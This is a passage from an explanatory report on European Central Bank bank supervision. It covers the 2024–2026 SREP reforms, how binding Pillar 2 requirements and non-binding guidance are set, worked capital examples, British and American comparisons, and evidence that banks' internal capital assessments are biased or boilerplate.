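By the end of 2025, banks had about 12,000 open measures, or around 100 each, ranging from very severe to very minor. *SREP reform* (Sheridan, Woulfe and Catarineu Rabell, 2025) explains that until 2025, supervisors had to verify every element of a bank's response before closing a measure, however small the issue. This was thorough, but it took up a lot of time that banks and supervisors could have spent on more serious problems.

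### Reforms since 2024

The ECB had already begun to change its approach after receiving the expert group's report in 2023. In May 2024 Claudia Buch, the chair of its Supervisory Board, announced a broader reform that would finish with the 2026 review (Buch, *Reforming the SREP*, 2024). She wanted supervisors to focus on the most important risks and to act faster when banks failed to fix them.

One part of the reform builds on the multi-year assessment that the ECB introduced in 2023. Teams still examine all four elements every year, but they now spread the detailed work over several years. Governance has nine modules, including pay, internal audit and risk culture. A team might study pay closely one year and internal audit the next, and return to each more often at a large or complex bank. If a bank's risks have not changed materially, the ECB may also update its decision only every two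 years. This schedule saves effort, but a problem could grow in an area not due for review. The yearly core assessment should catch larger problems, and the team can bring a module forward if it sees a new risk.

The ECB now also issues its decisions earlier and makes them shorter. The 2025 review was due to end in October and the 2026 review in September, according to Management Solutions' *Technical note on SREP Supervisory methodology 2024* (2025). Decisions now concentrate on severe weaknesses and the reasons for any requirements instead of listing every finding. Banks must still act on the findings left out of the decision.

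The ECB's follow-up has become stricter in some ways and more lenient in others. BusinessLIVE's *ECB injects urgency into annual health checks on banks* (2024) reported that the ECB already had the power to penalise banks, but that long exchanges with uncooperative ones had weakened its influence. Buch promised to move more quickly from requests to binding requirements and then to periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until the bank complies. Jones Day's *ECB climate-related enforcement* recounts that the ECB imposed such a penalty in November 2025 on a bank that had missed a deadline for assessing its climate risks.

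Supervisors now do much less about minor problems. The ECB grades findings from F1, the least severe, to F4. Since July 2025, a bank has normally had twelve months to fix an F1 or F2 finding and can then close the matter itself. It must keep the evidence for five years in case supervisors spot-check it. For F3 and F4 findings, and for groups of F2 findings that are serious when taken together, the bank still has to submit a plan and proof, and the supervisor decides when the work is finished.

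The number of open measures has started to fall. In 2025 the ECB closed 1,200 more than it created, and by August 2026 the total had dropped by another 600. The ECB has also become more selective about creating them. In the 2026 review, 78 banks received new qualitative measures, and the number of new measures was about half that of the year before (trend.at, *EZB*, 2026). But the same review found cyber and ICT weaknesses at 92% of banks (Walker, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, 2026), so fewer measures do not necessarily mean fewer problems.

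In October 2026 the ECB was due to begin a one-off review of the remaining measures, which allows supervisors to stop following up findings that no longer matter much. That should give them more time for severe cases, but it also makes the total a poorer guide to whether banks are fixing their weaknesses, because supervisors can now remove a measure without checking the fix.

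## Binding requirements and non-binding guidance: how the add-on is set

In its yearly decision on a bank, the ECB lists the problems the bank must fix and sets two capital figures, the binding Pillar 2 requirement (P2R) and the non-binding Pillar 2 guidance (P2G).

### Two articles of the same directive

Article 104a of the Capital Requirements Directive lists the situations in which a supervisor must impose a P2R. The main one is that Pillar 1 misses or understates some of the bank's risks. Another is that the bank's ICAAP or governance falls short of the law's standards and other measures are unlikely to fix this in time. The supervisor must justify the amount in writing and may set it only to cover the bank's own risks. Separate buffers cover risks to the financial system as a whole.

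P2G is set under Article 104b and is meant to prepare banks for a severe downturn. The ECB derives it mainly from stress tests. It groups banks by how far their CET1 ratio falls in the adverse scenario, and supervisors then choose an amount from the range for that group. This amount comes on top of all the bank's capital requirements, and the bank cannot count the same capital towards both the guidance and a requirement.

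Regulators describe the layers as a stack, with Pillar 1 at the bottom, then the P2R, then the buffers, then the guidance. Losses use up the top layer first. The table shows what this means for the imaginary bank, which has a P2R of 2%, buffers of 2.5% and guidance of 1%.

| Capital ratio | Layer the bank has run into | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5% or more | None | None |
| 12.5% to 13.5% | Guidance | The supervisor asks for an explanation and a plan, but payouts face no automatic limit |
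| 10% to 12.5% | Buffers | The law automatically limits dividends, bonuses and interest on Additional Tier 1 |
| Below 10% | P2R, then Pillar 1 | All such payouts stop, and the supervisor can order new capital or, in the end, withdraw the licence |

Article 141 of the directive sets the automatic limit, which bankers call the maximum distributable amount. The limit depends on how much of its buffers the bank still has. A bank in the lowest quarter of the buffer range may pay out none of the profits it has not yet added to its capital. A bank in the second, third or top quarter may pay out 20%, 40% or 60% of them.

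A bank can pass the normative test and still have to cut its dividend. In the recession that the imaginary bank projected for its ICAAP, its ratio fell to 11.4%. That is above its binding minimum of 10%, but it leaves only 1.4 of the bank's 2.5 points of buffers, a little over half, which puts the bank in the third quarter of its buffers. If it then made a profit of €50 million, it could spend at most €20 million on dividends, bonuses and Additional Tier 1 interest combined.

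Because the buffers sit on top of the P2R, a higher P2R also raises the ratio at which these limits begin, while higher guidance does not.

### Why the ECB separated them

Until 2016 the ECB gave each bank a single binding Pillar 2 figure. In December 2015 the European Banking Authority confirmed that banks had to meet this figure before counting capital toward their buffers, so a large Pillar 2 figure brought a bank closer to the payout limits. Early in 2016 the prices of Additional Tier 1 bonds fell sharply, as investors worried that Deutsche Bank and others might have to stop paying interest on them. In that year's review the ECB moved the part meant for downturns into non-binding guidance, and in 2019 the EU wrote the distinction between requirements and guidance into law.

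There was a sound reason to make the guidance non-binding, beyond calming the bond market. Capital set aside for a recession is of little use if the bank is penalized for using it then. But a supervisor who fears large losses in a downturn has less power to insist that the bank hold the capital. The directive partly makes up for this by letting supervisors impose a binding requirement on a bank that repeatedly fails to meet its guidance.

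The 2019 law also changed what a bank could use to meet its P2R. The ECB had previously required banks to meet all of it with CET1. The P2R now has the same composition as Pillar 1, where CET1 must make up 4.5 of the 8 points (56.25%) and Tier 1 must make up 6 (75%). According to Buch (2025), in *Reviewing the Pillar 2 requirement methodology*, this reduced the CET1 banks needed for their P2Rs from 1.8% of risk-weighted assets to 1.0%, although their risks had not changed. It was the largest movement in the P2R in the years Buch covers.

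Supervisors can require more than 56.25% of a P2R in CET1 where a bank's circumstances call for it. 24matins' *Notification SREP 2026* (2026) gives La Banque Postale's P2R for 2027 as 2.25%, with 1.266% in CET1, which follows the ordinary rule. Société Générale's *Communication des exigences prudentielles de capital applicables au 1er janvier 2027* (2026) gives a P2R of 2.37%, with at least 1.39% in CET1, where the ordinary rule would produce 1.33%. This P2R includes 0.12% because, in the ECB's view, the bank has set aside too little against bad loans made before 26 April 2019. The 1.39% is consistent with requiring all of that 0.12% in CET1 and applying the ordinary rule to the rest.

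### Artea bankas in 2026

Artea bankas, Lithuania's fourth-largest bank, disclosed a P2R of 2.55% and guidance of 1.75% for 2026. Moody's, in *AB Artea bankas* (2026), lists most of the other layers of capital, including a capital conservation buffer of 2.5%, which every EU bank must hold, and a buffer of 1% for banks that are important to the national economy.

Moody's puts the total requirement at 15.3%, using the previous year's P2R of 2.56%. The layers it names add up to 14.06%, about 1.24 points less. Most of the difference is probably Lithuania's countercyclical buffer, which the authorities can raise when credit is growing fast and release in a downturn.

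| Layer | Total capital (% of risk-weighted assets) | Of which CET1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar 1 minimum | 8.00 | 4.50 |
| P2R | 2.55 | 1.43 |
| Capital conservation buffer | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Buffer for nationally important banks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Other buffers (the remainder) | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Requirements and buffers | 15.29 | 10.67 |
| P2G | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| With guidance | 17.04 | 12.42 |
| Artea's capital, December 2025 | 23 | 19 |

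At least 56.25% of the P2R must be CET1, which is 2.55% × 0.5625 = 1.43% of risk-weighted assets. Buffers and guidance must consist entirely of CET1. Moody's figures imply risk-weighted assets of about €2.8 billion, so the P2R is roughly €72 million, of which at least €41 million must be CET1. The guidance adds €50 million.

Artea has 8.3 percentage points more CET1 than it needs to avoid limits on payouts, but only 7.7 points more total capital, and the limits apply once either margin is used up. The total capital margin is smaller because the rules let Artea meet 4.6 points of Pillar 1 and the P2R with cheaper kinds of capital, but it has only about 4 points of those and has to use CET1 for the rest.

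The ECB had lowered Artea's P2R by 0.01 percentage points from the year before, which is less than €300,000 of capital. Probably no one can measure a bank's unmodelled risks that finely, particularly with so much judgement in the scores, so the second decimal place seems to come more from the arithmetic than from any finding about the bank.

Banks can usually name the cause of a larger change. ABN AMRO's P2R rose from 2.25% to 2.60% for 2026, mainly because of its interest-only mortgages, whose borrowers repay no principal until the loan ends. The increase raised the bank's CET1 requirement by 0.20 percentage points.

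### Whether guidance is binding in practice

Artea's announcement refers to a "non-binding Pillar 2 guidance (P2G) requirement". The phrase contradicts itself, but many banks do seem to see the guidance as a requirement. In August 2026 the Slovenian bank NLB announced its guidance (0.75%) together with its P2R, citing the EU rule that companies must publish inside information, meaning information likely to move the price of their securities. That suggests NLB thought investors would care about the decision, though it did not distinguish between the importance of the two figures.

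Analysts, however, keep the guidance separate from the requirement. Moody's compares Artea's capital with the 15.3% requirement and mentions the guidance separately. With the guidance included, the layers Moody's names would alone total 15.81%. ABN AMRO's published CET1 requirement of 11.5% also excludes guidance. Leaving it out makes sense for owners of Additional Tier 1 bonds, because falling below the guidance does not by itself stop their interest payments.

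Guidance probably matters most to banks with less capital to spare. ING had a CET1 ratio of 13.1% in June 2026 and faces a requirement of 11.12% for 2027, a gap of about two points. If its guidance equalled the 1.1% average from the 2025 review, it would take up more than half of that gap. ING's managers would have to treat the guidance as a constraint on dividends or explain themselves to the ECB. Artea has almost six points of total capital left even after its guidance, so the legal status of the guidance hardly affects its day-to-day decisions.

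Most banks are well above the guidance, so it is hard to tell from current data how binding it would be under pressure. In a recession, many of them might fall below it at once, which would test whether the ECB and investors would really let banks use this capital.

### The old method and the new one

The ECB set P2Rs with a four-step method up to and including its 2025 review. From the 2026 review it uses a new method, in which supervisors set an amount for each risk from ranges tied to the scores. The results of the 2026 review take effect on 1 January 2027.

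| | Reviews up to 2025 | From the 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The bank's overall score gives an initial P2R | The score for each relevant risk gives a range of amounts |
| Role of the ICAAP figures | They divide the initial P2R among the risks | They have no direct role |
| Role of judgement | Supervisors check and adjust the amounts, partly by comparing the bank with its peers | Supervisors judge the score, the amount for each risk and the bank's overall profile |
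| Final figure | Supervisors add the amounts back together | Supervisors add up the amounts and consider whether the total suits the bank as a whole |

The imaginary bank shows the difference, using invented percentages. Under the old method, its overall score of 3 might lead to an initial P2R of 2%, or €80 million. Its ICAAP estimates were €300 million for credit risk, €200 million for interest rate risk and €100 million for operational risk. If supervisors divide the P2R in the same proportions, credit risk accounts for 1%, interest rate risk for 0.67% and operational risk for 0.33%. If they then decide that the figure for interest rate risk is low compared with similar banks and raise it to 0.8%, the final P2R would be 2.13%.

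If the bank had estimated its interest rate risk at only €100 million, the initial P2R would still be 2%, because it came from the score. But interest rate risk would account for just 0.4 percentage points of it, and credit risk for 1.2. A biased estimate would thus have changed how the add-on was divided, and would have lowered the total only if supervisors failed to correct the part that was too small. The ECB's decision to stop using these figures directly changes the calculation less than it may first appear.

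Under the new method, the team starts with the individual scores. A score of 3 for credit risk might allow an add-on from 0.8% to 1.4%, and the team picks 1.1% because of the property developers. It picks 0.5% for interest rate risk and 0.3% for operational risk, each from the range for a score of 2. The total is 1.9%, or €76 million. The team then considers whether the risks could make each other worse because, as Buch points out, a bank's profile may be more complex than the sum of its parts.

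Under the old method, the imaginary bank's ample liquidity could also offset its weak capital score and lower its initial P2R. A risk-by-risk method makes that much less likely.

Buch says the reform has two main aims. The first is to make P2Rs robust, so that they cover what Pillar 1 leaves out without counting any risk twice. The second is to simplify the procedure, so that banks can see which risks produced which parts of their P2R and address those risks. Buch adds that supervisors will be able to raise the P2R more directly when a bank has not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its controls or governance and other measures have failed.

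The ICAAP keeps an indirect role. Supervisors still judge its quality, and their opinion affects the scores for the business model, governance and risk management. Article 104a also requires them to take their review of the ICAAP into account when deciding how much capital is adequate. A bank that measures its risks carelessly may therefore end up with a higher P2R, although a low estimate of its capital needs does not directly reduce the requirement.

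That should make it easier for banks to be candid. Under the old method, a bank that reported a large interest rate risk could draw supervisors' attention and get a bigger add-on, which a bank that played the risk down might avoid. But the original case for Pillar 2 was that a bank knows things about itself that no regulator does. A supervisor working from common scores may misjudge an unusual risk, such as a shortfall in a pension fund, that the bank has measured well. Some banks may also put less effort into an estimate that no longer directly affects what they have to hold. After one review cycle, it is too early to know which effect is larger. A rise in ICAAP totals would suggest that banks are being more candid now that they have less reason to keep those totals down.

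### What the reviews have produced

In March 2025 Buch did not expect the new method to cause abrupt changes, and the first results match that expectation. On 19 November 2026 the ECB (2026) announced that capital requirements would stay "broadly stable for 2027". The review covered 108 banks, according to Banca d'Italia's *Meccanismo di Vigilanza Unico* (2026). ING's P2R stayed at 1.70%, and NLB's fell from 2.10% to 2.07%. The ECB partly intended this stability, since it spent 2025 testing the method internally. The total amount of capital is therefore little help in judging whether the new method measures risk any better.

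The November 2025 results, the last under the old method, show how much P2Rs differ between banks. The ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* reports scores for 105 banks. The average overall score was 2.5, the best since 2016, compared with 2.6 a year earlier. No bank received a 1, and roughly a quarter had scores between 3 and 4. Three-quarters of the banks kept their 2024 score, 19% improved and 6% got worse.

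The average P2R for 2026 was about 2.1% in total capital, and the CET1 part was 1.2%, according to an ECB press release (2025). The middle half of banks had CET1 P2Rs between 1.1% and 1.4%, the narrowest spread in recent years. For a bank with €4 billion of risk-weighted assets, the difference between 1.1% and 1.4% is €12 million of CET1 capital.

The range may be narrow because large euro area banks have become more alike, or at least because the weakest have improved. The ECB's figures on scores partly support this, since most of the upgrades were among riskier banks. But a narrow range also weakens the incentive the P2R is supposed to create. If being riskier than other banks raises a bank's requirement only slightly, it has little financial reason to spend heavily on better controls.

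Some smaller add-ons address a specific problem, so the bank at least knows exactly what the ECB objects to. Six banks had an extra charge of 0.10 to 0.20 percentage points because they had made too little progress in managing loans to heavily indebted companies. Another 14 had an add-on to their leverage ratio, averaging 0.16 percentage points.

Average CET1 guidance fell from 1.3% to 1.1%. The ECB attributes the fall to banks' large profits in 2024, which absorbed much of the loss in the 2025 stress test even though projected losses from credit, market and operational risk were higher. Counting profits is reasonable because they do protect a bank, but it means guidance can fall after good years, when banks could most easily build up capital, and rise after bad ones.

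Requirements, buffers and guidance for 2026 added up to 15.6% of risk-weighted assets in total capital and 11.2% in CET1. Banks held 20.2% and 16.1% in mid-2025. Because they had almost five percentage points to spare on average, a small change in a typical bank's P2R would not force it to raise capital, though it might still affect how much the bank chose to lend or pay out.

### The British and American versions

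In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has long set its binding add-on, called Pillar 2A, risk by risk. It publishes a method for each main risk. For concentration, it calculates an index of how unevenly a bank has spread its lending and uses it to find a range of possible add-ons. For pensions, it tests how much the deficit in the bank's pension scheme would grow under stress. The ECB's new method is similar, but the PRA still compares its results with the bank's own ICAAP figures when it sets the amount.

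The PRA buffer is the British counterpart of P2G. It covers losses in a downturn, and a bank that uses it faces closer supervision but no automatic limit on payouts. The PRA can also enlarge the buffer if it finds serious weaknesses in risk management or governance, generally by 10% to 40% of the CET1 that the bank needs for Pillar 1 and Pillar 2A. For the imaginary bank, which needs €225 million of CET1 for those two layers, that would add €22.5 million to €90 million. The PRA therefore adds capital for poor management through non-binding guidance, whereas the ECB can include it in the binding requirement.

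The Federal Reserve used to be able to reject a large bank's capital plan because the process behind it was poor, even if the bank had enough capital. It began annual reviews of the largest American banks' plans in 2011, and in March 2014 it rejected the plans of Citigroup and the American subsidiaries of HSBC, RBS and Santander on these grounds. Citigroup's projected capital ratios had stayed above the minimums under stress, but the Federal Reserve doubted the bank's ability to project revenue and losses across its global business. Citigroup had to drop its plans for a higher dividend and a $6.4 billion share buyback.

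A rejection was public and affected shareholders immediately, which gave directors a strong reason to fix the process. It also avoided using extra capital as a substitute for better management, which the Basel Committee had warned against. Banks complained, with some justification, that they could not tell in advance what standard they had to meet. A capital plan could also only pass or fail, whereas supervisors can raise a P2R by a tenth of a percentage point for a modest weakness.

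The Federal Reserve dropped this power for most banks in 2019, citing improvements in those banks' planning, and let it lapse for the rest by 2021. Examiners still assess capital planning in their ordinary supervision. Since 2020 each large bank has instead had a stress capital buffer of at least 2.5%, which depends mainly on its losses in the Federal Reserve's own stress test. As with the ECB's new method, the calculation does not use the bank's own estimate of its risks.

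## Biased numbers and boilerplate: what supervisors found in banks' assessments

Supervisors have two complaints about banks' own assessments, and people often run them together.

Some assessments are boilerplate. The bank files every document the supervisor asks for, but the assessment doesn't affect its decisions. Other assessments are biased. Managers rely on them, but the numbers tend to understate how much capital the bank needs to cover its risks.

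A biased ICAAP could easily be more dangerous than a boilerplate one, because the bank acts on it. Suppose the imaginary bank doubles its lending to property developers. If its ICAAP is boilerplate, this year's edition repeats last year's paragraphs on credit risk, and the loan officers have never seen either. With a biased ICAAP, the officers may work every day to limits derived from it, but those limits may rest on a total of €368 million instead of €600 million because the bank chose its correlation and confidence level to suit itself.

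To detect boilerplate, a supervisor has to check whether the bank's figures affect its decisions, such as whether a bad stress test changed a lending limit, the price of a loan or a dividend. Figures that stay the same while the loans change are a warning sign, and so is wording that matches the supervisor's own guide. These checks would not reveal bias. For that, the supervisor has to compare the bank's estimates with many years of actual losses, or with a second estimate from someone with no stake in the answer, and look at the direction of the errors. Bad data and crude models should make estimates too high about as often as too low, so estimates that are mostly too low suggest that someone's interests influenced them.

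Biased and boilerplate assessments also need different remedies. If a supervisor tells a bank to make more use of a biased assessment, the bias spreads through the bank's decisions. Correcting the numbers in a boilerplate assessment doesn't change what the bank does.

### What 37 assessments contained

The ECB's *Report on banks' ICAAP practices* (2020) is based on documents that 37 banks submitted in April 2019. The sample leaned towards larger banks and covered every country under ECB supervision. Reviewers completed the same questionnaire for each bank, and the bank's supervisory team then checked the main results. For many topics, the reviewers recorded whether a bank had explained what it did or had merely mentioned the topic, for instance by copying a phrase from the ECB's guide. This is about as close to a direct measure of boilerplate as any supervisor has published, but it is generous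 to the banks because the reviewers did not judge whether an explanation was convincing.

The table shows how many of the 37 banks described using the economic perspective for each purpose. This perspective compares a bank's own estimate of its risks with its internal capital.

| Purpose | Banks that explained the use | Banks that only mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring capital adequacy | 27 | 4 |
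| Allocating capital within the bank | 20 | 11 |
| Strategic planning | 17 | 11 |
| Setting variable pay | 7 | 5 |
| Pricing products | 6 | 9 |

Most banks monitored the figure their internal risk assessments produced, but far fewer let it affect what they charged borrowers or paid traders, where it would have cost someone money.

In their own stress tests, a third of the banks had at least one adverse scenario in which they fell below the management buffer they had set themselves, yet only a few worked out what they might do about it. At several banks, the estimated economic risks came close to internal capital or exceeded it, and none of these banks explicitly took action in response. A board may reasonably decide to accept a result that assumes an unlikely disaster, but one would expect a record of that decision, and the documents did not contain one. The ECB wrote that banks often regarded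 stress testing as just "a regular annual exercise" of the finance department.

Every bank produced a capital adequacy statement, the document meant to make the board accountable. All the board members had signed it at one bank in three, and nobody had signed it at one in four. More than half of the statements did not explain the main weaknesses of the ICAAP, so a director who read only the statement would not have learned how reliable its figures were.

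The underlying data were also poor. About a third of the numerical templates that banks had to submit in 2019 arrived late or contained errors that a simple plausibility check could catch. In that year's supervisory review, the ECB's teams rated risk data and IT infrastructure "weak" or "inadequate" at 69% of the banks they assessed.

A large limitation of the study is that the reviewers took the documents at face value. This would underrate banks with good practices but thin documentation and overrate banks that didn't follow their own manuals. The ECB had reason to suspect overrating, at least on data quality, because its on-site inspectors kept finding that practice fell short of what the documents described.

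Later reviews suggest partial improvement. The ECB's *Aggregated results of SREP 2021*, which cover 108 banks, report that some supervisory teams still doubted whether banks could produce reliable three-year capital projections. Of the recommendations on capital that year, 14% concerned the planning process and 6% the way banks identified and measured their risks. By the 2025 review, capital adequacy scores had improved slightly, but the ECB again reported concerns about the quality of capital planning and reliability of projections. These doubts are about banks' competence more than their honesty, since a projection can be unreliable without favouring the bank.

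### Which way the numbers lean

The 2020 report also contains evidence on bias, though the ECB did not set out to measure it, and the evidence is mixed.

The bias was clearest in what banks counted as capital. On average, their internal capital was 16% higher than their CET1. At that rate, the imaginary bank, with €600 million of CET1, would claim €696 million. About half of the banks included Additional Tier 1 instruments and about a third included Tier 2 debt, mostly without justifying it, although the ECB generally objects to both. A third of the banks added hidden reserves, the amount by which assets are worth more than the accounts show, but only a quarter deducted hidden losses. Some of this may be legitimate, because hidden reserves can be real and some ICAAPs cover more subsidiaries than the regulatory figures do. But investors had been marking down banks' shares relative to their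 accounts, which the ECB took as a sign that some banks' internal capital should have been below the regulatory figure.

Banks also tested themselves against milder crises than regulators did. Their CET1 ratios fell by an average of 3.3 percentage points in the worst of their own scenarios, compared with 4.8 points in the EBA's 2018 stress test. For the imaginary bank, with €4 billion of risk-weighted assets, the difference is €60 million of capital. Only about one bank in ten had an internal test harsher than the EBA's, although banks are supposed to design their own scenarios around their greatest weaknesses. One bank's CET1 ratio was higher under stress than before it.

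The constraints in the EBA's method could explain part of that gap. Still, the ECB saw the gap as a sign that many banks had chosen scenarios that were too mild or missed their main vulnerabilities, or had failed to estimate realistic losses from a scenario.

By contrast, the risk estimates do not look as if banks systematically shrank them to escape capital requirements. In a broader sample of roughly a hundred banks, the ICAAP total averaged 127% of the Pillar 1 requirement, and most statistical models used a confidence level of 99.9% or higher. After allowing for the P2R, the binding requirements took up 52% of banks' regulatory capital on average, while the risks in the ICAAP took up 58% of internal capital.

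Even so, the 127% figure makes banks look more cautious than they were, because the ICAAP has to cover risks that Pillar 1 omits. Interest rate risk in the banking book and other such risks made up about 19% of the average ICAAP. Without them, the figure drops to roughly 103%. This is a crude calculation from averages, and the ECB, which had the underlying data, said banks' estimates were noticeably higher for the Pillar 1 risks too. The largest, globally important banks reported totals 11% below Pillar 1. They are the most diversified banks and rely heavily on statistical models, so their low totals could reflect real differences in risk, models that understate risk, or both.

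The ECB's supervisory teams had examined the risk estimates more closely in 2019 and found material deficiencies in half of them. The report does not give the direction of the errors, so the finding shows that the numbers were unreliable but not whether they were biased.

A separate review did measure the direction of errors, in banks' internal models under Pillar 1. After five years of checking, the ECB concluded that large euro area banks had undercounted their risk-weighted assets by €275 billion, or 12%, according to Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021). One cause was that banks underestimated how much they would lose when a borrower defaulted. These models understated risk overall even though supervisors had approved them, so ICAAP models, which need no approval, probably tend to understate it too.

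In the US, the Federal Reserve criticised a similar habit in *Capital Planning at Large Bank Holding Companies* (2013). Some banks' stress scenarios assumed that customers would see them as stronger than their rivals, so that they would gain market share in the crisis, an assumption that could not hold for every bank at once.

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority reviewed self-assessments by 36 banks, insurers and pension funds in *Self-assessments of governance, accountability and culture* (2019). The institutions admitted to many weaknesses, some of which they had known about for years, yet their boards and senior leaders tended to conclude that their own oversight was effective. The assessments covered management and contained no capital figures, but they suggest that leaders can be candid about their organisation's weaknesses and still judge themselves leniently.

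### The 2023 expert group

The ECB appointed five experts in September 2022 to examine its whole supervisory review. Sarah Dahlgren, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, had been an executive vice president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Ryozo Himino, the chair, had led Japan's financial regulator. Fernando Restoy chaired the FSI, the BIS's training institute, and Carolyn Rogers was senior deputy governor of the Bank of Canada. The fifth, Matthew Elderfield, a former deputy governor of the Central Bank of Ireland, left in December for another job, so the report has four authors. According to an ECB press release (2023), Himino stepped down in March to become deputy governor of the Bank of Japan, less than two weeks before the group's mandate ended. He and Rogers had both been secretary general of the Basel Committee, so the group knew Pillar 2 first-hand and had no obvious reason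 to be hostile to it.

They had seven months and what they called unrestricted access. They drew on more than 85 documents, including anonymised confidential material, inspection reports and supervisory teams' risk assessments. They held over 70 meetings with supervisors, banking associations and foreign authorities, and surveyed banks and supervisory staff. They do not mention any ICAAPs among the documents, so their view of the assessments probably came mostly from people who read them.

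In their *Assessment of the European Central Bank's Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process*, Dahlgren, Himino and colleagues called the ECB's way of setting the P2R "conceptually weak" because it combined two incompatible approaches. Under a holistic approach, the supervisor judges the bank as a whole and asks for more capital if the overall score is worse, whatever the reason. Under a risk-by-risk approach, the supervisor estimates the possible losses from each risk Pillar 1 misses and adds them up. A badly run board raises the requirement under the holistic approach, but it does so under the risk-by-risk approach only if someone can connect it to a likely loss.

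The ECB set the total using the holistic approach and used the ICAAP only to divide it up. So €40 million of the imaginary bank's initial P2R was labelled credit risk, although nobody had estimated that the bank needed another €40 million for that risk. Supervisors also had to devise separate shares for governance and the business model, which ICAAPs do not cover.

The expert group observed that the final requirement usually stayed close to the figure the score had produced, while the breakdown followed the ICAAP. The ECB did not publish the breakdown or send it to the bank, so the group conceded that the inconsistency had little practical effect. But producing the breakdown took a great deal of time. Banks' methods varied so much that supervisors struggled to understand them or to come up with alternatives, even when they thought the figures unreliable. More than two-thirds of the problems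 that the ECB's internal quality reviewers raised were about these breakdowns.

The group wrote that banks' self-evaluations are "often subject to biases", which may become more significant when ICAAPs play a prominent part in setting the P2R. It gave no figures or examples. The claim is plausible and agrees with some of the ECB's 2020 findings, but it rests on the group's experience and what it heard in interviews.

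A bank that never saw the breakdown could not tell what it gained by understating one risk, so its incentive to do so under the old method must have been rather weak. Some of the bias probably had other sources. A low figure reassures investors and attracts fewer questions from supervisors. Inside the bank, the head of a division that has to earn a return on the capital assigned to it has reason to argue that its risks are small.

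The score, which supervisors produced themselves, already determined most of the total, so the ICAAP's role was smaller than press coverage suggested. In *ECB told not to take banks' word for it when assessing risk*, a Reuters report published the same day, Canepa and Jones wrote that the ECB should stop relying on self-assessments and do "its own homework". The ECB's press release did not mention ICAAPs. It quoted Andrea Enria, then chair of the Supervisory Board, who said the findings strengthened the case for more "adaptable, intrusive and risk-focused" supervision.

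Dahlgren and colleagues recommended that the ECB first ask whether its mixed method was any better than a purely holistic one. In the longer run, it should develop its own tools for estimating the risks that Pillar 1 leaves out, as Britain's PRA had done, and use ICAAPs only as "ancillary information". It could apply the full method to larger banks and a simpler one to the rest. They also thought the ECB relied too much on capital requirements. If a bank cannot earn an adequate return for its shareholders, raising more equity will not make it viable, because it will then have more shareholders to pay. They wanted the ECB to require extra capital for a weak business model or poor governance only where qualitative measures had failed or were unlikely to be enough. The risk-by-risk method that the ECB adopted for 2026 follows much of this advice.

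### Why capable institutions produce paper

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer gave this kind of rule its usual name in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A regulator can prescribe a technique, such as fitting a certain filter to a chimney, or a result, such as a limit on emissions. It can also require a firm to study its own risks and plan how to control them. Coglianese and Lazer argue that planning rules make most sense when firms differ too much for a single technique to suit them all and the regulator cannot easily measure results. Banks meet both conditions because their risks vary and nobody can observe the failures they avoid.

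The weakness of planning rules is that a firm plans with its own interests in mind, and these only partly overlap with the public's. Shareholders benefit from thin capital, while depositors and taxpayers bear some of the losses. We would therefore expect bias where a bank has discretion and caution is expensive, which matches the findings on internal capital and mild scenarios. These incentives don't explain the findings on loan pricing as well. Charging risky borrowers more also benefits shareholders, yet only six banks explained how they used the ICAAP to do it. The others may have had better pricing tools, or may not have believed their own ICAAP.

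Planning can still help when the regulator ignores the plan's conclusions. Lori Bennear, in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), studied American states that made factories plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Factories under these laws cut their releases by more than others did, although the effect seemed to last only about six years. Something similar may have happened at banks. In 2015 a third of the banks in an ECB sample ran stress tests that looked only one year ahead, but by 2019 three years was standard. Capital adequacy statements had also improved since 2017. But these are improvements in the documents, and the average fall in capital that banks projected under stress had barely changed, from 3.0 to 3.3 points. Nobody has made a comparison like Bennear's for ICAAPs, between the later losses of banks that had to write them and those of similar banks that did not.

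Kimberly Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) offers a harsher explanation. American law treats companies more leniently if they have programmes to prevent misconduct. Courts and regulators can see whether a programme exists much more easily than whether it works, so companies have a reason to invest in the visible parts. Krawiec argues that many such programmes are largely for show, lowering a company's legal risk without changing how its staff behave.

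The phrases that banks copied from the ECB's guide look like a clear case of compliance for show, but neglect, or a risk department with too few people and bad computer systems, better explains two other lapses. Many banks neither got their directors to sign a statement nor checked their templates for blank cells. A bank interested only in appearances would surely have done both, since they are the easiest parts of compliance.

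In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), Michael Power argues that people who may later have to defend their decisions come to prefer procedures that leave evidence behind, even when they are not cynical. Producing the evidence, he says, gradually displaces the judgement it was supposed to record. After the financial crisis, he applied the argument to banks in *The Risk Management of Nothing* (2009), which criticised risk systems designed around what auditors could check.

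Power's argument applies to supervisors as much as to banks, and it fits the evidence on supervisors best. The ECB's review took up to 14 months. Some of the people the expert group consulted described supervisors as busy ticking boxes, with little time left to think about a bank's main problems. The group did not fully endorse that criticism, but it agreed that the list of required checks was too long. The breakdown of the P2R closely fits Power's description, because quality reviewers spent much of their effort on figures that the bank would never see and that seldom changed the result. Even the ECB's 2020 study gave banks a reason to document more, because it graded them on what they had documented.

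German banks blame the supervisor more directly, complaining that the ECB prescribed so much that the ICAAP stopped being useful to them as an internal tool. The phrases banks copied from the guide are consistent with this, and the ECB conceded part of the point in 2026 when it replaced many of its expectations with options. But over-prescription cannot be the whole explanation. In 2019 about three-quarters of the banks had a properly worked-out normative perspective, which is built around legal ratios that regulators define in detail. Fewer than half had an equally developed economic perspective, where the ECB left banks free to choose their methods. If prescription were the main problem, the economic perspective should have been the better developed of the two. A bank might answer that the economic perspective was itself the supervisor's idea, and that the bank had good reason not to run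 its business on it.

Boilerplate may become more common now that the ECB has cut the link between the ICAAP and the capital requirement, because risk managers will find it harder to get money for better models. The ECB still scores the quality of the ICAAP, but if Krawiec is right, banks will concentrate on whatever the scorers can see. The ICAAP matters a little more to banks under the PRA, which compares the bank's figures with its own and can ask the bank to explain a large gap.

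## Banks that failed after their own assessments had been reviewed

Supervisors normally keep their dealings with a bank confidential, but they often have to publish an account after a costly failure. Such accounts of five banks (three British, one American and one Swiss) help to show what supervisors knew before each failure and what they did about it.

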